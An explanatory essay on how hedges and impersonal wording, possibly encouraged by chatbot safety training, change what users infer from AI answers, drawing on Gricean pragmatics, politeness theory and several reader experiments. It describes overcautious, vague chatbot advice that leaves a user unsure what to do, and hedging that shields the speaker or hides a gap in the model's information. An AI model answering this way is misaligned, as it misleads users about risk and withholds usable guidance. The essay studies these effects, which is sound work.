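# How hedging and impersonal wording from safety training change what users understand

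## What does an answer communicate besides its literal content?

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people work out what a speaker means from the words of a sentence. Readers usually learn more from an answer than it states. They also form a view of how sure the writer is, what the writer would do in their place, and whether the writer would admit a mistake. These beliefs are part of the answer's *communicated content*, which is what a reader comes to believe from it beyond the literal meaning of the words, including what the speaker thinks and recommends. Hedges, words such as "may", "perhaps" or "I think" that weaken a claim or the speaker's backing for it, can change communicated content considerably without changing the stated facts. So can an impersonal register, a style that avoids "I" and "you" and favours phrases like "it is recommended".

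This matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them to avoid harmful answers. If that training also makes the models hedge more or write more impersonally, it could change what users understand even when the facts in the answer stay the same.

### One question, two answers

In a constructed example, a user who takes blood pressure pills asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. A plain answer might be: "Avoid ibuprofen unless your doctor has approved it. It can raise your blood pressure and make your pills work less well." A cautious answer might be: "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make blood pressure medication less effective. Caution may be advisable, and a healthcare professional should be consulted."

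Both answers give the same, sound pharmacology. HealthLink BC, a Canadian health-information service, lists ibuprofen among the over-the-counter medicines that people with high blood pressure may need to avoid, for the same two reasons. How strict the advice should be depends partly on the blood-pressure pill. For ramipril, Patient's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* (2026) tells readers to avoid the combination, which can also damage the kidneys, and to take paracetamol if they need pain relief. For amlodipine, another common pill, Patient's *Can I take Amlodipine and Ibuprofen together?* (2026) considers a single dose separately. The user in the example never named the pill, which gives an honest adviser a reason to be unsure, but the cautious answer does not mention this.

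The wording leaves open quite different conclusions. The entries below are possible readings, not measured results.

| What the reader wonders | From the plain answer | From the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| How big is the risk? | Big enough to give up a common painkiller | Perhaps small, perhaps poorly understood, perhaps too serious for a chatbot to discuss |
| What should I do? | Leave it alone until a doctor agrees | Ask somebody; what to do until then is unclear |
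| Who answers for the advice? | The chatbot, until a doctor overrules it | The professional, or me |
| What is the attitude towards me? | Direct, and concerned with my case | Careful, respectful or indifferent |

The second row probably matters most. Suppose it is eleven at night and the user can't reach anyone until morning. With the plain answer, they know what to do until then. With the cautious one they still don't, and some readers will take the tablet because they assume a real danger would have come with a firmer warning.

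The plain answer also has qualifications. "Can" describes what the drug does to some people, and "unless your doctor has approved it" sets a condition. Neither suggests that the speaker has doubts.

### Why an added "may" invites an explanation

The standard account of how readers reach such conclusions is the one the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. It starts from the *cooperative principle* that people in a conversation expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the exchange calls for. *Grice's System*, a course handout, lists the four maxims that make this principle more specific. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (quantity), avoid saying what they believe is false or lack adequate evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner).

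Speakers often break these maxims, but hearers assume cooperation by default, which lets them work out things that nobody said. Grice called the result an *implicature*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* (2005) defines as something meant, implied or suggested that is distinct from what is said.

Suppose a user asks what to do and reads "caution may be advisable". Under Quantity, a cooperative writer would normally give the stronger, more useful answer, "don't take it", so the reader looks for a reason the writer didn't. The obvious explanation, under Quality, is that the writer lacked the evidence for it. Since the writer could foresee this inference and did nothing to prevent it, the reader concludes that the writer is unsure. "A healthcare professional should be consulted" prompts the reader to look for a similar explanation under Manner, since "ask your doctor"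 is shorter and clearer.

Such conclusions are not certain. Grice held that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. For example, "caution may be advisable, by which I mean that you shouldn't take it" is clumsy but consistent. People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of how people and language models express uncertainty, list politeness and the wish to limit one's accountability. An *epistemic hedge* is one that speakers use because they are unsure, and a *cautionary hedge* is one that they use out of tact, self-protection or policy, whether or not they are unsure. The same "may" can be either, so the reader has to guess which is meant.

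The guess has a mathematical form. In the Rational Speech Act framework, which Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, take over from the cognitive scientists Noah Goodman and Michael Frank, a listener considers each state the speaker could be in. The listener weighs that state by how likely it was beforehand and by how likely a speaker in that state would be to choose these words:

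P(unsure | "may") ∝ P(unsure) × P("may" | unsure)

As a hypothetical example, suppose a reader thinks an adviser is equally likely to be sure or unsure, and expects unsure advisers to hedge 80% of the time and sure ones 20%. The reader's confidence that the adviser is unsure should rise from 50% to 80% if the answer says "may", and fall to 20% if it has no hedge. If sure and unsure advisers hedged equally often, the reader's confidence should stay at 50% in both cases.

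### Blurring a claim and backing away from it

The linguist George Lakoff introduced the word "hedge" to linguistics in the early 1970s, with a narrower meaning than it has now. He studied expressions like "sort of" and "largely", which make membership of a category fuzzier or sharper. One can say that a penguin is sort of a bird, but saying this of a raven is absurd because a raven is plainly a bird.

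Linguists then extended the term to cover how firmly a speaker backs a whole claim. Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982) separated the two uses in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, using recordings of doctors talking to one another in a large pediatric intensive-care unit, where there was plenty of real medical uncertainty to express. They called the first kind *approximators*, which make the claim itself looser. "His feet were sort of blue" is a looser claim than "his feet were blue", and "about 5% of patients" is true when the figure is 5.3%, while "exactly 5%" is false. They called the second kind *shields*. "I think his feet were blue" makes the same claim about the feet as "his feet were blue" but commits the speaker to it less firmly.

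The distinction is useful, but real sentences do not always fit it. *Hedging*, a review of the concept on the website of the European University Viadrina, agrees with the linguist John Skelton's objection that the division holds up only in the abstract. The ibuprofen example supports the objection. The "may" in "caution may be advisable" looks like a shield, but it weakens a piece of advice more than a factual claim. It is closer to what the linguist Bruce Fraser called a hedged performative, as in "I must advise you to remain quiet", where "must" relieves the speaker of some responsibility for the advice. The chatbot's sentence goes further than Fraser's because it doesn't mention anyone giving the advice.

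Some linguists would also count leaving out the adviser as a hedge. *Hedging* describes work on scientific writing that includes passives and other impersonal constructions because they don't tell the reader who is responsible for a claim. The problem with this view, according to the review, is that almost any expression can then be a hedge. Keeping hedges and impersonal register separate also lets an experimenter change one without changing the other.

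### Commitment and face

A shield reduces a speaker's *commitment*, the degree to which others can hold the speaker to a claim if it proves false. According to *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024), people normally expect someone who asserts a claim to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain the grounds for it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it turns out to lack support.

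A puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore raised in 1942 shows how closely assertion is tied to belief. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation, which Zheng and colleagues adopt, is that people who assert something vouch for their own belief in it, so the speaker here denies a belief they have just vouched for. A hedge removes the conflict, which is why "It may be raining, though I don't believe that it is" is an ordinary thing to say.

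Suppose the user's doctor says one tablet would have been fine. The user can fairly complain that the plain answer was too strict, but can't say the same of the cautious answer, because caution "may" have been advisable however things turned out. The cautious wording protects the speaker from criticism, but it also gives the reader less to act on.

*Politeness* (Brown and Levinson, 1987) gives the best-known account of people's social reasons for lowering their commitment to what they say. It rests on *face*, a person's public self-image, which Brown and Levinson took from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The term is close to the everyday sense of "losing face" (eLanguages, *Social interaction and face*). Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to act without interference. Advice and warnings impose on the hearer's freedom to choose, so they threaten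 negative face, and speakers soften them with hedges, passives and statements of general rules. On this account, "a healthcare professional should be consulted" is polite because it avoids telling this particular user to do anything.

But Brown and Levinson also described how people drop the softening when a matter is urgent or when bluntness serves the hearer, as in "Your headlights are on!" A warning about a drug interaction seems to be a similar case, so a reader who expects bluntness about real dangers could take a soft warning as evidence that the danger is slight.

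The speaker also has face to protect. *Hedging* emphasizes that a speaker who fears being wrong can hedge now and say later that the claim was only tentative. How well the idea applies to chatbots is uncertain. Brown and Levinson based their theory on conversations between people, other scholars dispute that it fits every culture, and a chatbot has no obvious reputation of its own, though the company behind it does.

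### Where training comes in

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which enables it to write fluently about almost anything, including poisons. *Harmlessness training*, or safety training, is the part of later training that rewards avoiding harmful answers. In a common version, human raters, or another AI model following written instructions, compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the less harmful one. Developers use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much raters would like them. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the score applies to the whole answer, training can change how often the chatbot uses words like "may" without anyone writing a rule about them. If raters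 tend to prefer answers that sound careful, careful-sounding phrases can become more common along with the refusals developers wanted, regardless of how likely the model is to be right.

That mechanism could produce the effect, but we shouldn't assume that it does. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that points the other way from preference training in general, in which reward models score hedged statements below plain ones.

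Where this does happen, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a hedge or its absence. Suppose, with the same invented numbers, that training has led a chatbot to hedge 80% of its medical answers, reliable and unreliable alike. The word "may" then carries no information about doubt, and a well-informed reader would stay at 50% with or without it. A reader who treats the chatbot like a human adviser would still move to 80% after a hedge and drop to 20% without one. Other users may have learned that chatbots hedge everything, and skip over the "may". They avoid reading doubt into a routine hedge, but they will also miss the hedge when the model has good grounds for doubt.

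If training rather than doubt shapes an answer's wording, readers could infer uncertainty, tact, legal self-protection or a lack of concern. Grice's account alone is not enough to predict which.

### Can a model commit itself to anything?

The idea of commitment assumes a speaker, and philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot is one. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition, so the question seems unlikely to be settled soon.

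Williams and Bayne take seriously the case that chatbots make assertions. Informing people is arguably part of what chatbots are for, users distinguish their factual statements from the stories they write on request, and chatbots defend and retract claims much as people do. But assertion may require understanding, beliefs and intentions, some grasp of other minds, and a place within a practice that has norms. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) develop the point about norms in *AI assertion*, arguing that an asserter must be open to sanction by those it deals with and that even fine-tuned models are not. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report errors. It responds to correction, but losing credibility is not bad for it in any way. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) likewise finds no speaker in a model's output who assumes responsibility.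 *The Polite Liar* (2025), by contrast, treats a model that outputs "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar as making an assertion it has no standing to make.

The developer might be the one who asserts what a chatbot says, just as a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour is the one making the request, although she speaks the words. Williams and Bayne doubt that this fits a general-purpose chatbot, since nobody at the company wrote or approved the particular answer about ibuprofen. They call such answers "proto-assertions" and compare the chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about the day.

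Zheng and colleagues gave Moore's sentences to 12 models, and nearly all of them ranked the sentences as people do, above flat contradictions and below ordinary statements. The models also accepted the sentences far more often (by 53 percentage points on average with reasoning switched on) when the context made clear that the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But the kinds of speaker the models attributed such sentences to did not match the situations in which the models would say them. The researchers conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers. This conclusion fits "proto-assertion" fairly well but hardly proves it.

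Researchers can study how readers interpret a chatbot's answers without first settling whether the chatbot has beliefs or attitudes. A user who takes the tablet because the chatbot "didn't sound too worried" has attributed an attitude to it, whether or not the attitude exists. Even *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, which defends the claim in its title, grants that the outputs seem meaningful and that people can gain true beliefs from them. An experimenter can show each of two randomly chosen groups one of the two ibuprofen answers, then ask how likely harm is, what the chatbot recommended, who would be at fault if things went wrong and how much the chatbot seemed to care. Researchers can study the model's doubt in the same way, by counting whether hedged answers turn out wrong more often than plain ones.

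## How do hedges change what readers believe?

Readers can judge both the claim in a hedged sentence (for example, how likely ibuprofen is to interfere with a blood pressure pill) and the speaker (for example, whether to ask that person again). The common view that hedging lowers trust confuses these two judgments. Experiments on human speakers suggest that a hedge usually lowers belief in the claim, while its effect on listeners' opinions of the speaker depends on what they find out later.

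### What speakers lose when they are wrong

*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) gave participants the same advice from two people, one who sounded confident and one who didn't. Participants were more likely to follow the confident adviser. Once they learned that the advice was misguided, they trusted the unconfident adviser more.

The researchers suggest that this happens because confidence works as a kind of pledge. Speakers who sound sure give listeners a reason to believe them because they accept a penalty if the claim proves false. If there were no penalty, everyone would claim to be sure and listeners would stop paying attention to confidence. In further experiments, participants chose either between advisers who differed in confidence or between advisers who differed in competence. They followed the more confident or more competent adviser,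 but when the advice was bad, they lost more trust in the confident one. So listeners seem to penalize speakers for breaking the pledge as well as for being wrong.

Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, found the same pattern using short workplace stories. In one, the participant plays a supervisor who needs a missing projector for a presentation. One colleague is sure that Louis took it to the central office, and another thinks so but isn't certain. Both are wrong. The participant then chooses which colleague to give a demeaning assignment and which to ask about kindergartens. Of 37 participants who compared a confident colleague with an unsure one, 27 (73%) gave the assignment to the confident colleague and 31 (84%) chose to ask the unsure one about kindergartens. Kindergartens have nothing to do with projectors, so the loss of trust spread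 beyond the subject of the mistake.

Participants also preferred to trust a speaker who had implied a false claim over one who had stated it. Some compared a colleague who said outright that Louis had removed the projector with one who mentioned only that Louis had given a presentation at the central office. About 73% chose to trust the colleague who had implied the claim, and 70% did in a repeat of the experiment. Who got the bad job did not differ significantly. Hedging therefore protected speakers from both losing trust and getting the bad job, while implying protected them only from losing trust, although Mazzarella and colleagues never compared a hedged claim directly with an implied one. Participants also had to choose between two colleagues, so the results show whom they preferred but not how far their trust fell.

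The finding about implied claims is disputed. Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2020) argue in *Commitment and communication*, based on three studies of promises, that explicit wording does not commit a speaker more than implied meaning does. Both results could be right, because a promise is a different act from a report about a projector. The dispute matters for the cautious ibuprofen answer, which hedges its advice and also leaves the reader to infer "don't take it". If Bonalumi and colleagues are right about advice as well as promises, only the hedge does much to protect the speaker.

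Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, measured how much a speaker's credibility changes. Participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who both identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but unsure about the passenger. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 after reading the statements, again after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning how good the evidence for it had been.

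| What participants knew | Confident witness | Unsure witness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 |
| Both identified the wrong man | 2.67 | 4.10 |
| He had an identical twin, so the mistake was reasonable | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Experiment 2: statements only | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Both identified the right man | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Neither could have seen his face | 3.43 | 3.94 |

The confident witness's rating changed by more than a point in each experiment, while the unsure witness's stayed near 4. The unsure witness lost no credibility after proving to be right, so participants did not penalize underconfidence. They also cared whether the confidence was justified. Learning about the identical twin restored most of the confident witness's credibility, and a lucky guess damaged it.

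In the experiment, the unsure witness hedged one point out of three and stated the others plainly. The result therefore favors speakers who seem to know which of their claims are shaky. It doesn't show that a chatbot should hedge everything, because the experiment didn't test a witness who hedged every claim.

All of these speakers were human. A colleague can be embarrassed by a mistake and has reasons to avoid another, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

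### Hedges that cost persuasion and hedges that don't

When listeners don't yet know who is right, they are more likely to believe a confident speaker. In the first of Pozzi and Mazzarella's experiments, 63% of participants initially believed the confident witness over the unsure one. Similarly, Blankenship and Holtgraves (2005) found that "powerless" speech, marked by hedges, hesitations and tag questions such as "isn't it?", tends to make a message less persuasive.

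Durik and colleagues (2008) found that hedges can make written arguments less persuasive but don't always do so, and that it matters whether the writer hedges the data or their interpretation. That makes sense if readers expect a careful writer to be tentative about what a result means, but worry more when the writer is tentative about what the result was.

The choice of hedge matters too. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an experiment on AI answers, cite marketing research in which "probably" persuaded people more than "possibly", and "I feel like" more than "it feels like". In both pairs, the more persuasive phrase plausibly makes the speaker sound surer. Counting the hedges in an answer without considering which ones they are can therefore be misleading. "I'd say it's probably the ibuprofen" and "it could possibly be the ibuprofen" both contain hedges, but the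 first gives the reader more guidance.

Readers can also judge how good an argument is separately from how much it convinces them. *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (Quensel, Falk and Lapesa, 2025) reports that hedging and storytelling have contrasting effects on objective and subjective argument quality. A hedge that makes a text less convincing does not necessarily make readers think it is badly argued.

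### Turning "likely" into a number

To act on a hedge, readers have to turn it into something like a probability. Researchers usually study this by asking people what percentage they would attach to a phrase. In the best-known example, from 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

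People agree more on how to rank expressions of confidence than on what probabilities they convey. Pozzi and Mazzarella cite research in which raters consistently ranked "positive", "certain", "sure", "think" and "suppose" in that order, from most to least confident. But a reader can know that "I think" is weaker than "I'm sure" without knowing whether "I think" means 55% or 85% confidence.

People disagree similarly when they rate phrases that AI models produce. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked three raters per language to score the certainty of such phrases from 1 to 7, then grouped the scores into weak, moderate and strong. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.45 for English, 0.44 for French, 0.38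 for German, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin.

That agreement is modest for a choice among three categories, and ordinary readers probably agree even less, because the researchers had selected raters whose judgments matched their own on a trial set. The raters mostly agreed about which phrases were weak, but disagreed more about where moderate certainty ended and strong certainty began. Readers are therefore likely to recognize "I'm not sure" as doubt, but some may read "it is most likely" as a caveat and others as a firm yes.

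### Kim and colleagues' test of hedged AI answers

Kim and colleagues ran the most informative of these experiments on AI answers. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", at the start of half the answers. Another saw an impersonal hedge there instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and the third saw no hedges. The rest of each answer was identical across the three groups, and the hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers.

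In the table below, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the group that saw no hedges.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |
| Beliefs about the system's trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
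| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI by about six percentage points and raised their accuracy by about nine. The gain came from questions the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from 33.0% without hedges to 47.8% with them. People with no AI got 64.7% of those questions right, so the hedges reduced overreliance but left much of it in place.

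Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the answers and were less willing to use the system. One complained that it was "very non-committal". But their view of the system's trustworthiness, which covered qualities like ability and integrity, hardly changed. These results count against the simple claim that hedging lowers trust, since people can apparently think a source is honest and competent and still not want to use it.

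Impersonal hedges such as "it's not clear" had no significant effect on agreement, confidence or accuracy, and every effect was weaker than for first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure". But when Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that impersonal hedges affect belief in an answer less than first-person hedges do.

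Comparing plain and hedged answers within each group even suggests the opposite, since agreement fell more with impersonal hedges. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, agreement was 84.7% for plain answers and 70.9% for hedged ones, a significant drop. Among those who saw first-person hedges, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of all the system's answers, including the plain ones, while "it's not clear" made them warier only of the answer it appeared in and may have made the plain ones look better by comparison.

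Participants' later written comments fit this explanation. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed the uncertainty to the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often attributed it to conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). A few in both groups suspected other motives, such as avoiding liability.

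If this is right, impersonal wording might protect a chatbot's reputation by making a gap in its information look like uncertainty about the subject. Someone who reads "it's not clear whether ibuprofen is safe with this pill" could conclude that doctors don't know, when the chatbot just hasn't been told which pill they take.

### When does a random hedge help?

The gain in accuracy also depends on how bad the AI system was. It was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people doubt it was likely to help. Kim and colleagues' exploratory figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a better system. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge went with a rise in participants' accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. When it was right, the hedge went with a fall from 94.8% to 83.1%. If *p* is the share of answers that the system gets right, adding such hedges at random would change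 users' accuracy, in percentage points, by

15.2 × (1 − *p*) − 11.7 × *p*

This is positive only when *p* is below about 57%. The same calculation for first-person hedges gives a break-even point of around 70%. With a system that is right 90% of the time, users would lose about nine points if impersonal hedges were placed at random.

These figures are weak evidence. People would probably treat a reliable system differently, and comparing whole groups makes hedging look better, with no loss of accuracy on the questions the AI got right. Still, the calculation shows why the study does not support hedging everything. Today's chatbots answer most factual questions correctly, so hedges help only if they appear on wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

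The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and the participants took part that September. The model's age matters fairly little, because the researchers wrote the hedges and set the error rate themselves. When the participants took part may matter more, because ChatGPT was then less than a year old. People who have since read thousands of chatbot answers could have learned to take hedges more seriously, or to ignore them.

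### Plain answers sound confident

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an answer from an AI called Marvin, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's". The participants had to say whether they would rely on Marvin or look the answer up. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time after confident openings, and just as often after plain ones such as "The answer is". After uncertain openings, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

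A chatbot that hedges only some of its doubtful answers makes the rest look more reliable than they are.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) looks at fuller answers and compares how likely people thought an answer was to be right with the model's internal confidence. Users tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers with the model's default explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the gap between users' confidence and the model's narrowed, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges that reflect the model's confidence can therefore help users in a way that random hedges can't.

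Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on uncertain openings only about 10% of the time, while Kim and colleagues' participants gave the same answer as the AI on more than 70% of hedged questions. The tasks explain much of this apparent difference in sensitivity to hedges. Marvin's openings gave people only the hedge to go on, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants saw a full answer with sources. They could also match the AI by working out a yes-or-no answer themselves, as the group without AI did 58.4% of the time. In ordinary use, a hedge comes with several plausible paragraphs, so its effect is probably closer to what Kim and colleagues found.

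### What readers learn from a miscalibrated speaker

Zhou and colleagues also studied how people adjust to a particular AI. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds and found out after each one whether they had chosen well. Players won a point for relying on Marvin if its answer was right, lost a point if it was wrong, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. Someone who thinks the answer has probability *p* of being right expects to gain *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points by relying on it, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A player who cares only about points and looks up an answer that starts "I'm not certain, but maybe" therefore takes the phrase to mean worse than even odds.

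When Marvin was calibrated, so that its confident answers were always right and its uncertain ones always wrong, players chose correctly 97% of the time. In another version, five confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Players chose correctly in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and only 86% of the later ones, although Marvin was by then perfectly calibrated. They also relied on uncertain answers somewhat more than other players did (9% against 3%), even though those answers were never right. A few confident wrong answers seem to have made all of Marvin's wording less useful to them.

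Too much hedging did less lasting damage. When Marvin hedged five of its right answers in the first 20 rounds, players scored 66% in the miscalibrated rounds but recovered to 98% afterwards.

The recovery may not carry over to models that training has made too cautious, because it depended on two conditions that chatbot users rarely have. Marvin stopped hedging right answers after 20 rounds, and players learned the truth every time. Somebody who avoids ibuprofen because of a vague warning, for example, never finds out whether the tablet would have been fine.

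The phrases came from GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models that Zhou and colleagues queried in 2023. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of players to remove people who weren't trying. The main finding has held up with newer models, but the effect was smaller. Rathi and colleagues used phrases from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both from 2024, and found that people relied on confident English openings 66% of the time, compared with nearly 90% in the earlier study. They used trivia questions from that study, but their participants were bilingual and the phrases were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that the public has become more sceptical.

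### The same reader in two languages

Rathi and colleagues mainly tested whether a hedge affects readers the same way in every language. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three language pairs: English and French, English and German, and English and Japanese. Each person saw 30 questions in each language, along with the opening words of an AI's answer to each, and decided whether to rely on that answer. Comparing the same person's choices in two languages largely rules out the possibility that a difference arises because, say, Japanese speakers trust computers more.

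In German and French, people treated weak and moderate expressions of certainty much as they did in English. In Japanese, they relied more on every kind of answer that expressed a level of certainty, including hedged answers. For strong expressions, reliance was 79% in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French.

This is probably because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. In the hypothetical example of the adviser who says "may", the hedge raised the reader's confidence that the adviser was unsure from 50% to 80%. If advisers who were sure hedged 60% of the time instead of 20%, that confidence would rise only to about 57%. Readers can learn to discount hedges without doing this calculation, just from hearing many hedges from people who turned out to know what they were talking about.

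More hedging may not make users more careful. In Rathi and colleagues' tests, 59% of the certainty markers that GPT-4o produced in Japanese were weak ones, far more than in English. But Japanese users discounted the hedges and relied more on the confident statements that remained. Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong expressions by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used them. The estimated risk was higher in Japanese (11.7%) than in English (7.5%).

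The same could happen within English if people come to see routine hedging as the way chatbots talk. That is an extrapolation from one language to a style of speech, and only an experiment with habitual chatbot users could confirm it.

### Marking the whole answer or its parts

An answer usually contains several claims, some more doubtful than others. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it helps to show readers which parts are uncertain. Its 192 participants received difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right half the time. One group saw no uncertainty information. Each of the other three saw a different display: a bar showing uncertainty about the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. No group saw hedging phrases, so the results apply to verbal hedges only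 by analogy.

More detail did not make people more careful. Participants who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than the group with no uncertainty information (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw the diagram agreed about as often as that group, but they clicked on a source for fewer questions (31.8% against 55.7%) and searched the web for fewer (24.7% against 34.2%). The bar for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement or checking. Pointing out the doubtful parts of an answer may make people feel that somebody has already vetted the rest.

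Confidence in the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the groups. But the bar and the diagram both lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 on a 5-point scale to 4.09 and 3.96 respectively.

None of the displays made participants more accurate. The group without uncertainty information got 65.7% right and the other three got between 61.7% and 64.8%, with no significant differences. This contrasts with Kim and colleagues' finding for first-person hedges, even though both studies used the same kind of questions and the AI was wrong equally often. The words "I'm not sure" might work better than a red bar. But Villavicencio and colleagues also required participants to have experience with language models, and many said they checked the answers because they already knew AI makes mistakes, so they had less to learn from a warning.

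Each level of detail had its own design, so the study can't separate the effect of the detail from the effect of the design. A diagram of supporting and opposing arguments also gives people more to read than a bar does, which could be why they stopped looking elsewhere. A cleaner experiment would use words. It could put the same "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer for some readers and next to the one doubtful claim for others, then compare how often each group checks the other claims.

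## When do readers hear tact or self-protection in a hedge?

A hedge lowers belief in a claim when readers take it as a sign of doubt. But people also hedge to spare someone's feelings or to avoid blame. When a polite colleague says "you may have sent the wrong file", most people conclude that they did. Readers who suspect either motive discount the hedge, and if the claim is bad news, they can end up more certain of it than the speaker is.

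### Possible deafness and possible insomnia

People take a probability word to mean a higher probability when it describes something worse. Patients who hear that they "probably" have cancer, for example, assume a higher probability than patients who hear that they "probably" have a cold. Psychologists call this the *severity bias*. Weber and Hilton, who described it in 1990, attributed it to a "worry effect", in which severe events draw attention to higher probabilities.

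Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005) proposed in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* that hearers may treat "probably" as mere politeness in criticism or bad news, because they expect speakers to soften statements that threaten the hearer's face. In their study, 112 students in Leeds estimated what probability a speaker might have in mind when saying "possibly" or "probably". Some statements were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and others were criticisms or impositions, such as "You will have to drive me to the airport". The median estimate for "possibly" was 55% in neutral statements and 74% in threatening ones, and for "probably" it rose from 66% to 85%. However, all the threatening statements were about the hearer and none of the neutral ones were, which could explain part of the difference.

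Bonnefon and Villejoubert then tested the severity bias in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). Participants imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia. The two conditions were about equally common in France, where the study took place. For each one, participants rated how well ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the doctor thought. The probability a participant rated highest for a condition is the *peak*. Participants then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he wasn't sure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully.

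The final sample had 810 people. The researchers had removed 131 who considered insomnia the worse news and 16 who didn't say which was worse.

| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak, everyone | .59 | .67 |
| Share who heard tact | 17.4% | 60% |
| Average peak among those who heard tact | .71 | .74 |
| Average peak among those who heard doubt | .57 | .55 |

Deafness seemed more probable overall, mostly because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about it. If only 17.4% had heard tact in the deafness sentence, and the peaks in the two groups had stayed the same, the average for deafness would have been about .58, slightly below the figure for insomnia. The 295 people who heard doubt in both sentences showed no severity bias, with average peaks of .57 for insomnia and .56 for deafness. Fewer than 4% of participants showed the reverse of the pattern the theory predicts,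 hearing tact about insomnia and doubt about deafness.

Participants in the study explained the doctor's motive last, so some may have chosen a high probability out of worry and then picked "tactful" to make sense of it. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, report that in later studies the two answers were still related when the motive question came first. That makes question order less of a concern, but participants still chose their own reading of the motive, so something else about them could explain both answers.

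People in the experiment inferred a higher risk from a hedge when they heard it as tact than when they heard it as doubt. But nobody read the plain sentence "you will go deaf soon", so the results don't show that adding a hedge makes a warning more alarming.

In the earlier ibuprofen example, "Caution may be advisable" could reassure some users, but the results suggest that others may hear a gentle way of breaking bad news and conclude that the danger is serious.

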